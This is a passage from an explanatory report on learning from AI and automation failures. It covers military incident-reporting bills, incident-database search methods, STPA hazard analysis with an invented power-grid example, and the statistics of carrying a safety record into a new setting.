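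Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith, and the department could not punish them for the report alone. Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that this protects contractors less than they may hope, because the department could still act against them on other grounds. They also expect some companies to become more reluctant to share unfinished models. McGregor makes a similar argument about civilian companies, but there the risk is a lawsuit rather than a lost contract.

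For certain incidents, the department would need a written plan to correct the problem and proof that the correction was in place before anyone continued to use the system. Few AI reporting schemes require this much. The secretary would also have to protect classified and commercial information, and send Congress an annual report from 2027 to 2031 giving the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrections made. The report would be unclassified but could have a classified annex, so engineers outside the military might learn that a type of failure was common without learning how it happened.

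Another part of the same draft would have the Pentagon aim to make new AI models available on its general platforms within 30 days of their public release. Investigating a failure in the previous model may take longer than that.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It focuses on the companies that supply frontier models.

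| | House programme (May draft) | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors | Companies that supply frontier models |
| What they report | Harm, near misses, breaches of limits, poor performance and weaknesses | Mainly theft, tampering, security flaws and worrying model behaviour |
| Deadline for Congress | Once a year | Within seven days of a company's first report |

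Companies would have 72 hours to report theft or tampering, and seven days to report a security flaw or worrying behaviour. A repeat of the Tornado case would probably fall outside these reporting rules, because Patriot is not a frontier model, but another part of the bill would apply to it. Before using an autonomous weapon, or AI to support lethal targeting, the military would have to document the system's intended conditions of use, its known ways of failing and the assumptions behind it, which amounts to much of a safety case.

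The House passed its defence bill on 22 July 2026 with the reporting programme still in it, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme is not yet law. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes the Senate committee's version without mentioning such a programme, so negotiators could still drop it. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* reported in mid-November 2026 that staff were working on a compromise but neither chamber was likely to vote before December. The main disputes were over the size of the budget and the conflict with Iran.

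### Sharing between states

Governments have agreed that automation bias in the military is a probl, but they haven't agreed to tell one another about failures. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI by October 2024. The declaration, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, calls for states to train people to understand what a system can and can't do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons asks for similar measures. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't require states to report incidents.

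In 2021, Horowitz, who worked on the West Point study, and Scharre proposed an agreement between states on autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Under that agreement, the US and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other, exchanged information about collisions and other incidents, and met every year to review them. An equivalent for uncrewed ships and aircraft could keep states from mistaking a software fault for an attack.

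However, the naval agreement dealt with events that both sides had already witnessed. If an army's targeting software fails on its own test range, its rivals don't know, and telling them would reveal a weakness they could exploit. Allies have more reason to share, because they fly in the same airspace and often buy the same equipment. Britain's published findings on the Tornado exist because an ally's weapon killed a British crew.

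### Whether secrecy prevents learning

The people responsible for the Patriot missile system already knew about its friendly-fire problem, so the failure to fix it is hard to blame on military secrecy, which is often said to stop people from learning. CBS News reported that a 1996 Pentagon document described very high rates of friendly fire in tests in the early 1990s, and that the problem recurred in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. Phillip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons tests from 1994 to 2001, said the crews would have shot down friendly aircraft if they had been using real missiles. The Defense Science Board, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, found the failure "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never led to a robust fix.

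For about a decade, then, the military had the record but did too little in response. Publicity would not have told the Army anything new, but it might have helped indirectly, since allied governments and pilots' families could have demanded a repair.

After the deaths, commanders quickly barred crews from using fully automatic mode and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted form of IFF, according to Trench Art. The same article mentions reports that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024. Those reports are unconfirmed and concern another country's crew, so they are weak evidence of whether the US Army's changes worked.

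The US Navy's submarine force is a better example of learning from failures without opening the records to the public. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. It then set up SUBSAFE, a programme that requires physical evidence that every part keeping water out meets its standard. SUBSAFE inspectors can stop a submarine from sailing. Since then the Navy has lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been through the full certification.

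The difference between SUBSAFE and Patriot seems to be authority more than openness. SUBSAFE's inspectors could refuse to certify a boat, while Patriot's testers could only report what they had seen. The House draft would require proof of a correction before further use, which would give military AI a similar check if the officials in charge enforced it. Their job would be harder than the submarine inspectors' because an AI model can change every month, much faster than a hull does.

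There is also evidence that the US military is slow to learn in general. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the military's use of lessons from modern battlefields "slow and incomplete". That criticism concerns training and doctrine as a whole, not AI in particular.

Secrecy hinders learning more outside the armed forces than within them. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and SpaceNews reported that only a summary went online. A railway engineer can learn from the summary that crews relied too heavily on the software, but can't examine the evidence to see whether a signal control room has the same weakness.

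## How a past failure becomes a requirement in a new setting

A public record of a failure helps engineers on another project only if they can find it and turn it into a requirement they can build to and test. The most useful record can be hard to find because it may involve a different company, product or industry.

### Why product names are a poor guide

In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, a post on the AIID's blog, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) call searching by the name of the model or its vendor the least reliable way to find relevant incidents. A widely used model is involved in incidents from many unrelated uses. If a utility plans to have a language model summarise outage reports, a search for the model's name might return cases of invented legal citations and romance scams. It would miss a far more useful case in which another vendor's model had left a dangerous fault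 out of a maintenance summary.

Searching by product works for ordinary software weaknesses, because a flaw in the code exists whether or not anyone exploits it. Kornilova and colleagues argue that many AI failures are different. A hiring model trained on biased records learns to reproduce their patterns, and the harm comes when an employer uses it to choose people. Hoffmann likewise warns that measures aimed only at models could neglect failures of human oversight and systems unsuited to their setting. In the incidents she studied, the risk of harm was only weakly correlated with a model's capabilities.

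Kornilova and colleagues therefore compare what the systems are for. This is difficult because news stories often describe a failure without giving the system's purpose, and in a company's internal records the purpose is hard to find among details of data handling, controls and approvals. Companies also keep much of this material confidential, so the comparison has to be based on the little they disclose.

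### Matching by intended use

The method comes from Trustible, a company with a platform for AI governance. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads each incident and writes a short statement of what the system was for, as someone might have written it before launch.
2. A language model reduces the company's description of its planned system to the same kind of statement.
3. An embedding model turns each statement into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
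4. A program compares the vectors and ranks the incidents by their similarity to the planned system.

The first step adapts a search technique in which a program rewrites a question as a plausible answer before searching, because answers resemble one another more than they resemble questions. A company planning a coding assistant could then find a case in which a quite different assistant produced unlicensed code. Researchers had already recorded the goals of some systems in the AIID by hand, but the work was slow and involved guesswork.

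The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top half multiplies each number in a by the corresponding number in b and adds up the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers that nobody can interpret individually. This invented example uses only three, which measure how much a statement is about carrying people, about electricity, and about acting alone in an emergency. A statement about a planned AI controller that disconnects damaged parts of a power grid has the vector (0, 4, 3).

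| System in the past incident | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's controller for power lines | (0, 3, 4) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| A program that predicts electricity bills | (0, 5, 0) | 20 / (5 × 5) | 0.80 |
| A robotaxi | (4, 0, 3) | 9 / (5 × 5) | 0.36 |

The other vendor's controller correctly ranks first. But the billing program ranks far above the robotaxi, although someone designing an emergency control can learn little from a wrong bill. Matching by intended use works well for finding relevant failures from other vendors, but much less well for finding them in other industries.

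An engineer could run a second search that leaves out the industry and describes only what the system does, such as "acts by itself in an emergency after classifying what has happened". In the example, dropping the first two numbers would give the robotaxi a score of 1, but every other system that acts alone in an emergency would also score 1, and someone would have to read a longer list.

Kornilova and colleagues do not report how often their matches are relevant. They acknowledge that the language model may misrepresent what a system was for. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the AIID, although the AIID says the post was not sponsored.

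The quality of summaries also mattered in older work at Argonne National Laboratory, which used machine learning to match the US Department of Energy's reports on past laboratory incidents with project documents. According to a University of Chicago project summary, the matching was less effective because people had written the incident summaries with varying quality and consistency. A language model might write more consistent summaries, but it could also make the same mistake in hundreds of them.

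### What the retrieval tests measured

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested a related task using 3,805 news reports on 815 incidents from an October 2024 copy of the AIID. Given one report, a model had to rank the incidents so that the one described in the report came near the top. The researchers trained the models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports.

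| Method | Correct incident in the top 3 | Correct incident in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing words | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparing words, with extra machine-written queries | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Best embedding model, titles and full descriptions | 98.2% | 99.0% |

With scores this good, the program could save the AIID's editors a lot of work, but it only had to recognise two accounts of the same event. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline has 54 workers treated and the other has 24 sent to hospital, but Amazon and bear repellent appear in both. An engineer planning a grid controller has no such clues to connect the project with a robotaxi crash. Russo and colleagues warn that a program that relies on similar wording may overlook causal mechanisms.

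The program improves overall with more training data, but not steadily, contrary to their conclusion. When they added older reports to the newer ones in five stages, the share of correct incidents in the top three rose from 92.1% to 94.0%, fell to 88.3%, and then rose to 95.3%, where it stayed.

*Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022) presents an earlier tool with a similar purpose, reporting that it matched about 94% of reports to the right incident but was less accurate with short texts. Broce and colleagues also suspected that incidents with few reports scored lower. Both weaknesses could matter for industrial planning, because a statement of purpose is short and a fault in a substation may get only one news story. Russo and colleagues found that short descriptions did slightly better than long ones, but many of those short descriptions may still have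 been longer than a statement of purpose.

### Showing incidents to developers

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) shows people related incidents while they design applications, so they don't have to open a search engine to find them. It works inside the tools that people use to write prompts, the instructions that make a language model perform a particular task. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 reports from the AIID and shows a more prominent warning symbol when many of them are similar. Clicking the symbol brings up related headlines, along with possible uses and harms suggested by a language model.

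The researchers first interviewed ten Google employees who wrote prompts, and the answers suggested that developers needed a reminder to think about harms. Three of the four employees with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the other six said so.

Another 42 people, mostly software engineers and product managers, then took part in a test of Farsight. Each had ten minutes to list the harms that an AI email summariser might cause. Next, 14 people used Farsight to study a program for detecting toxic text, 14 used a simpler version, and 14 used a written guide based on existing checklists. Finally, everyone listed harms for an article summariser without help.

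On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.00 more. The guide made almost no difference, as people who had used it named 0.14 fewer. The gain lasted after people stopped using the tool, but the final task came in the same session, so the study can't show whether they would remember to look for harms months later.

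People who identify more harms do not necessarily identify more likely or more severe ones. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored each harm's likelihood and severity without knowing which tool the person had used. The average scores did not change significantly. However, the raters agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so their scores could easily have missed a real difference.

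The study also does not show that the incidents caused the gain, because both versions of Farsight combined incidents with machine-written uses and harms, and no group saw the incidents alone. Participants rated the incident list lower than the other features. Some said the cases were not very relevant to their prompts, or that the articles took too long to read.

People also differed in what they saw in the same case. While working on the toxic-text detector, many participants came across an incident of bias in software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Some realised at once that their own program could have the same bias, while others passed over the incident. A list of similar cases therefore leaves the reader to do the most difficult part, which is working out why an old failure could happen again in a different product.

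### From the event to a requirement

Turning a past failure into a requirement takes little effort when the new product is nearly identical to the one that failed. In one of McGregor's examples, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children finds that YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos. The manager can turn the case directly into requirements for the technology, marketing and content moderation.

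When the old case comes from another industry, engineers need to do more before they write a requirement:

1. Strip the incident down to its causal pattern, leaving out the product, the place and the industry.
2. List what differs in the new setting, such as the people at risk, the time available and the other safeguards.
3. Check whether every part of the pattern can still occur. If one cannot, record why and stop.
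4. Describe the hazard that the new system could create.
5. Write a requirement that prevents the hazard or ends it quickly.
6. Design a test that a system with the old weakness would fail.
7. Choose a signal that would reveal the weakness during normal use, before it caused harm.

One accident can support several requirements. In May 2016, a Tesla driver died in Florida when his car, running on Autopilot, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. The NTSB found that the system could not identify a crossing lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe draws two possible requirements for the vision system from this accident. It must either detect predictable obstacles, such as a crossing lorry, or be used only where its mistakes cannot create a hazard. A company that cannot yet meet the first requirement can still meet the second by limiting where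 and how people use the system.

Engineers can also look at how others responded to similar failures. Popchanovska and colleagues applied nearly 24,000 labels to the responses they found in news articles, so their collection is a useful source of candidate requirements. But the number of organisations that chose a response does not show whether it worked, and some of the responses fall under "Avoidance & Denial", a category the researchers had to add.

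### Past failures as prompts for hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps engineers look for failures that have not happened yet. Its counterpart, CAST, is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) shows that both methods treat safety as a problem of control. If an investigator finds that a controller acted on an inaccurate model of the world, engineers can therefore ask whether the next controller could do the same.

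Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how to use the method on real projects. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, such as deaths or blackouts, and which hazards could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what those commands affect, and what information comes back.
3. Go through each command and find the conditions in which it would be unsafe.
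4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts the method for AI developers, splits an unsafe command into five parts: the controller, the command, how it is wrong, the conditions, and the resulting hazard. Analysts then turn the possible causes into safety requirements.

A spaceflight failure shows why this level of detail helps. A lander's software was supposed to switch off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. But the legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors registered this as a touchdown. According to slides from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. It wasn't supposed to be running yet. The engineers had started it early for a sensible reason, to spread the processor's workload more evenly, but the change created a new danger.

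In a later *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes the unsafe command as the computer disabling the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air. This description applies even when no part is broken. Here, the sensors detected a real vibration and the software followed its rules. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI: the system's state and surroundings can lead to an unsafe command even when every component works properly.

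The Cruise robotaxi's crash in San Francisco fits the same form, because its software commanded the car to move while a person was under it. The lander and the robotaxi otherwise have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the software used a wrong estimate of where things were and took an action that is normally right at the end of a manoeuvre. An engineer who knows either case can check a new control diagram for commands that would be dangerous if a similar estimate were wrong.

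Past incidents are most useful in the fourth step of STPA, where analysts have to imagine causes and often run out of ideas. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure to help beginners who get stuck and to reveal gaps in their work. A past incident can also help analysts get started, but it may keep their attention on one kind of failure, so they still need to go through the other possibilities.

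There is little evidence yet on how well STPA works for modern AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that people have only recently begun to apply it to frontier systems. The method also does not calculate how likely a failure is, so a company with a long list of unsafe commands still has to decide which to deal with first.

### A constructed example: from a robotaxi to a power grid

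In this invented example, a utility plans to install an AI controller on a regional power network. The controller measures voltage and current and classifies each disturbance. If it classifies one as a short circuit, it opens switches to disconnect a section of line. Disconnecting the section is meant to be the safe choice, as pulling over was for the robotaxi.

An engineer at the utility reads about the Cruise crash and reduces it to a causal pattern. After an emergency, a system takes a usually safe action based on a classification that the emergency has made unreliable. Nothing checks whether the action is dangerous in this case.

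The engineer then lists the main differences.

| | Robotaxi | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reason for the action | A car stopped in traffic may cause another crash | A short circuit can start a fire or destroy equipment |
| When the action is dangerous | Someone is under the car | The line is sound, and the lines around it cannot carry its load |
| Who may be harmed | A person at the scene | Thousands of people, most of them far away |
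| What happens if the system waits | The car blocks the road | A real short circuit continues |
| Time for a person to step in | Perhaps some, once the car has stopped | Almost none |

Next, the engineer checks whether each part of the pattern can occur on the grid. Disconnecting a line can be dangerous because its power shifts to neighbouring lines and may overload them. The classification can also be wrong, since a heavily loaded line with low voltage can look like one with a distant short circuit. This has happened with conventional equipment. The US-Canadian task force on the 2003 blackout found that a protective relay in Ohio switched off an overloaded line that had no short circuit, and that the failures then spread across the region.

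The last part depends on the utility's own design. If separate equipment already prevents the controller from overloading neighbouring lines, the pattern is broken and the engineer can record that and stop. Here, suppose there is no such check. The engineer can then complete the remaining steps:

- Hazard: the lines still in service carry more power than they can bear, because the controller has disconnected a sound line.
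- Requirement: the controller must not disconnect a line unless an independent measurement also indicates a short circuit and a calculation shows that the neighbouring lines can carry the extra load. It must never delay or block the conventional relays.
- Test: give the controller simulated and recorded disturbances that resemble a short circuit but are not one, including heavy loads, faults on neighbouring lines and faulty sensors. Repeat them when the grid is lightly and heavily loaded. Include real short circuits, and count both kinds of mistake.
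- Monitoring signal: after each disturbance, compare the controller's classification with what the relay records and repair crews found. Track how often the two differ, and how often the new check stopped a disconnection.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends "if-then" requirements for what a system should do once it is in a hazardous state. The engineer might add a requirement that if the remaining lines become overloaded, then the controller must stop disconnecting lines and alert the operators, while the relays can still act.

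Each disconnection that the check stops is a near miss, and the utility should investigate it even though no customer lost power. If the check stops no disconnections for months, the controller may be working well, or the check may have failed silently, as the alarm program did in Ohio in 2003. The utility can find out whether the check still works by regularly sending it a test case that it should block.

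The robotaxi crash prompted only one unsafe command. STPA has the engineer look for four kinds, which Dobbe also lists.

| How the command can be unsafe | On the grid |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it when it should not | It disconnects a sound line and overloads others |
| The controller does not give it when it should | It leaves a short circuit connected |
| The timing is wrong | It disconnects a line only after the equipment has caught fire |
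| It stops too soon or lasts too long | It reconnects a line while a crew is repairing it, or leaves a hospital without power after the repair |

The crash does not show how to prevent a reconnection that could kill a repair worker, a hazard arguably as serious as the blackout. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* warns that mistakes in timing and duration may be particularly hard to correct because AI systems can act much faster than people. Requiring an operator's approval is therefore unworkable for a disconnection that has to happen in a fraction of a second. Reconnection can usually wait, so the utility could require a person to confirm that the crew has left.

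### Likeness without a shared cause

An engineer who searches for similar cases may find one that looks relevant but has a different cause. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary teacher who writes a prompt for an AI system that gives feedback on essays. Farsight shows her stories about AI in education, but most are about students who use AI to cheat. Measures against cheating would not make the system's feedback fair or accurate.

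A search for precedents for the grid controller would probably find the 2003 failure of FirstEnergy's alarm program, since both involve software in a power network. Its lesson about out-of-date information is worth applying to the controller's display, but even an operator with perfect information couldn't stop a wrong disconnection in time. The relay error in the same blackout is a much closer match, so one event can provide both a misleading precedent and a useful one.

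A simple check is to imagine that the new system already has the remedy from the old case, and then work through the feared failure again. If the failure would still happen, the two cases probably do not share the cause that matters.

### Fixes that create new hazards

The remedy can also be dangerous in another setting. Cruise's fix kept a car where it was after a similar collision, which usually does no more than block traffic. The obvious equivalent for a grid controller would be to leave a line connected whenever the situation was unclear, but that may keep feeding power into a fire.

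The utility's more careful requirement also has a drawback. A broken line lying on dry ground may draw so little current that conventional relays don't detect it, and finding such lines may be the main reason for buying the AI controller. If the independent measurement doesn't detect the line either, the new check will stop the controller from disconnecting it, and the line could start a wildfire. During a drought, the utility might reasonably accept more unnecessary power cuts to avoid this. It would then need a different requirement for dry weather, with its own tests, and a reliable way to switch between the two.

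Engineers should therefore check each new requirement against the four kinds of unsafe command before they adopt it. The lander's engineers might have caught their mistake by asking what else would change if the touchdown software started early.

### When a search finds nothing

Some harms have no precedent in the public record, especially in energy and the military, and people could easily mistake a lack of reports for safety. Farsight's warning symbol, for example, depends on how many past reports resemble the prompt, so an application with a dangerous but entirely new use could get the calmest symbol. The possible harms that Farsight generates might still help, but they appear only if the person clicks.

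Kornilova and colleagues state that the lack of a matching incident "is not evidence of absence of risk". Strictly speaking, an empty search is evidence, but often very weak evidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that their design has a certain hazard. If it does, suppose there is a 10% chance that a similar failure is in the database and that their search finds it. If the design does not have the hazard, assume that the search finds nothing. After an empty search, the chance that the hazard is present is:

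(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 18%

The search has barely changed the estimate. With a database complete enough to give the search a 90% chance of finding a similar failure, finding nothing would reduce the estimate to about 2%. An empty search is therefore much stronger evidence in a field where most failures enter a searchable record than in one where companies rarely report them.

Analysts can use STPA to find hazards that have no precedent, because they start from the commands in the new system rather than from old accidents. The utility's engineer could have identified the danger to repair crews without reading about any incident. But analysts can still overlook a command or misunderstand the conditions in which people will use the system, and the same mistake can lead them both to find no relevant incidents and to list too few hazards.

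If the utility cites its search in a safety case, it should record the date, the databases and the search terms. Reviewers can then try other terms, such as "relay" instead of "AI", and the utility can repeat the search when new incidents appear.

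## How far a safety record counts in another setting

A search for past failures may find nothing because similar systems have worked well for years. Their operators will want that record to count when they move a system to another city or industry. How much the record should count depends on how much use it covers and whether the new setting is at least as safe as the old one.

### Counts, exposure and reporting

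A count of incidents is not a measure of risk. Risk is a rate, which means the number of incidents divided by the exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. Public databases also contain only the incidents that somebody reported, so their totals depend on three things:

reports = true rate × exposure × chance that somebody reports an incident

In this invented example, a company doubles the distance its delivery robots travel and also makes them safer.

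| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 10 million miles | 20 million miles |
| True rate per million miles | 10 | 8 |
| Incidents | 100 | 160 |
| Share that people report | 40% | 50% |
| Reports | 40 | 80 |

The number of reports doubles even though the true rate falls by a fifth. Dividing the reports by the distance travelled gives four per million miles in both years, which hides the improvement. Exposure data therefore solves only part of the problem if people's willingness to report also changes.

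Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reports of AI harm double in a year, he writes, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be detecting more harm, reporting more of it or using more AI. He calls road vehicles the one area of AI where the problem "largely does not exist", because people can count both crashes and miles. This overstates the case a little, since outsiders usually depend on the companies for the mileage.

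In other fields, it may be unclear what to count. Santoro writes that a hospital could count every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, or every patient visit during which an AI system is active. Each gives a different rate for the same harms. A power company faces a similar choice. Its AI controller might run for a year, give 5,000 commands and encounter three emergencies. That is a long record in hours, but if the company is worried about mistakes in emergencies, only those three events are relevant.

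Santoro advises a project by the AIID, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact that tries to get beyond raw counts. Its researchers sort types of incident into phases, depending on whether they are still rare, are spreading fast or have become a constant problem. They do this partly by estimating how often each type causes harm and how widely people use the systems involved. This could help a regulator decide which type to deal with first. But estimating how widely a system is used requires deployment data, which nobody collects for most uses of AI.

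### The rule of three

Even with good exposure data, a clean record proves less than people tend to expect. Suppose the probability of a fatal crash is the same in every mile, p, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

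e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a company has to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, arrived at 275 million because they used the rate for American drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

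If one death occurs, the company would need about 474 million miles instead of 300 million, because the chance of at most one death, e^(−pn) × (1 + pn), falls to 5% when pn is about 4.74. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to RAND's figure, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, apparently without being at fault. The result depends on whether those crashes count. The rule also assumes a constant death rate, but Waymo's cars drove those miles with many versions of the software.

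The shortcut fails when n is very small, so the upper bound p has to be found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. If the grid controller handled all three of its emergencies correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

The 95% here means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be better than the bound. To calculate that kind of probability, an assessor needs Bayesian inference, which starts from how likely each failure rate seemed before the test and updates those probabilities with the results.

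### Carrying confidence to a new setting

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a robotaxi's crash rate in its old city is below a target, and 70% confident that its rate in the new city is no higher than in the old one. If both judgements are right, the rate in the new city is also below the target.

The first judgement has a 5% chance of being wrong. In the worst case, all of that 5% falls within the 70% where the second judgement is right, so the probability that both hold is 70% − 5% = 65%. In general, the probability that two judgements both hold is at least the sum of their probabilities minus one. If these two judgements are independent, the probability is 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%. Both figures are minimums for the chance that the new city meets the target, because its rate could be worse than the old city's and still meet it.

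The 65% figure holds however the two judgements are related, as long as both concern the same kind of event and the same unit of exposure. The 66.5% figure also assumes that the new city is just as likely to match or beat the old city's safety if the old city is very safe as if it is only fairly safe. That is doubtful, because an excellent record is harder to match than a mediocre one.

By this calculation, even if the record were long enough to remove all doubt about the old city, the assessor could guarantee only 70% for the new one. Beyond a certain point, more miles in the old city help little, and the company should spend its money on finding out how the two cities differ.

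Regulators have relied on "no worse" arguments for decades. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) cite American rules that let a medical device maker show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and a French requirement that changes to a railway leave it at least as safe overall. They found that nobody had worked out what such a claim implies mathematically. They apply their analysis, which includes the subtraction above, to a case such as a nuclear plant that replaces the software of its emergency shutdown system.

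### Ariane 5

The "no worse" judgement was wrong for the European rocket Ariane 5. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course after about 37 seconds, broke up and exploded. The unit that measured its orientation and movement was practically the same as the one on Ariane 4, where the software had worked well.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a routine that aligned the instruments before launch but kept running after lift-off. The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed into a format that could hold only smaller numbers. Because Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4, the value became too large for that format, and the computer shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup computer ran the same software and had already failed.

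The routine had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On earlier models it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown, which happened once, in 1989. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. The engineers had found seven values that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, to limit the computer's workload and because they believed these values could not grow too large.

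The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. It recommended running complete simulations before any mission, with as much real equipment as possible.

Ariane 4's record was good evidence about Ariane 4, but another hundred successful flights would have added no evidence about Ariane 5, because the dangerous values occurred only on a trajectory that Ariane 4 never flew. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a system can be judged safe only in a particular environment, which is why the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own. Ariane's engineers could read every line of the code and had identified the risky conversion, but engineers working with a model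 that has learned from data may not know that such a limit exists.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The simple subtraction leaves out any testing in the new setting. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include it, but the assessor must first state how likely every possible failure rate is. Few assessors can justify so much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details they made up.

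Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for the few statements that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets our engineering goal". It then considers every set of prior beliefs consistent with those statements and reports the one with the worst result. For a record without failures, the worst case puts all the remaining doubt just above the rate that the company wants to rule out, where it takes the longest to disprove. If θ is the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than the goal g, and p is the rate to rule out, then after n clean miles

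confidence ≈ θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(p − g)n))

Zhao and colleagues take human drivers' death rate as p and a rate 100 times lower as g. With 90% prior confidence, the company needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95%, a quarter of RAND's figure. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the prior confidence, which the company has to justify before the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

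Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, and the company now wants to use it in City B with the same 95% confidence in its safety.

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further miles without a death in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of one in a hundred requires 19 million miles. The figure in the last row is higher than the 69 million miles it took to start afresh in City A because the assessor there was 90% confident that the car met its engineering goal. For City B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that the car is probably no worse than in City A. If the company can justify the original 90% confidence directly for City B, it should do so.

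Past a certain point, more safe miles in City A reduce the confidence that the method can guarantee for City B. This happens because the assessor's 20% doubt may belong entirely to the case where City A is extremely safe and City B is not, and every clean mile in City A makes that case more likely. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that the effect disappears if the new situation is probably no worse than the old one, whatever the old failure rate was. They call this property "unconditional improvement". In their example, engineers add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action, so the new system fails only where the old one would have failed too.

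A monitor that shuts the system down works for a reactor, where shutting down is nearly always safe. On the road, a monitor that stops the car can leave it on a railway line or in front of a fire engine, so it may fail where the reactor's monitor did not.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's range of likely failure rates as the starting point for a new system known to be no worse, although doing so looks cautious. Suppose the old system is equally likely to never fail or to fail half the time, and engineers improve it so that the bad version fails only once in 100 uses. The improved system then passes ten tests. Those results would almost rule out a system that fails half the time, but they are only weak evidence against one that fails once in 100 uses, because the improvement has made the remaining fault harder to detect. An assessor using the old range would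 expect about 0.5 failures per 1,000 uses, while the correct figure for the improved system is about 4.7.

### Comparing the conditions

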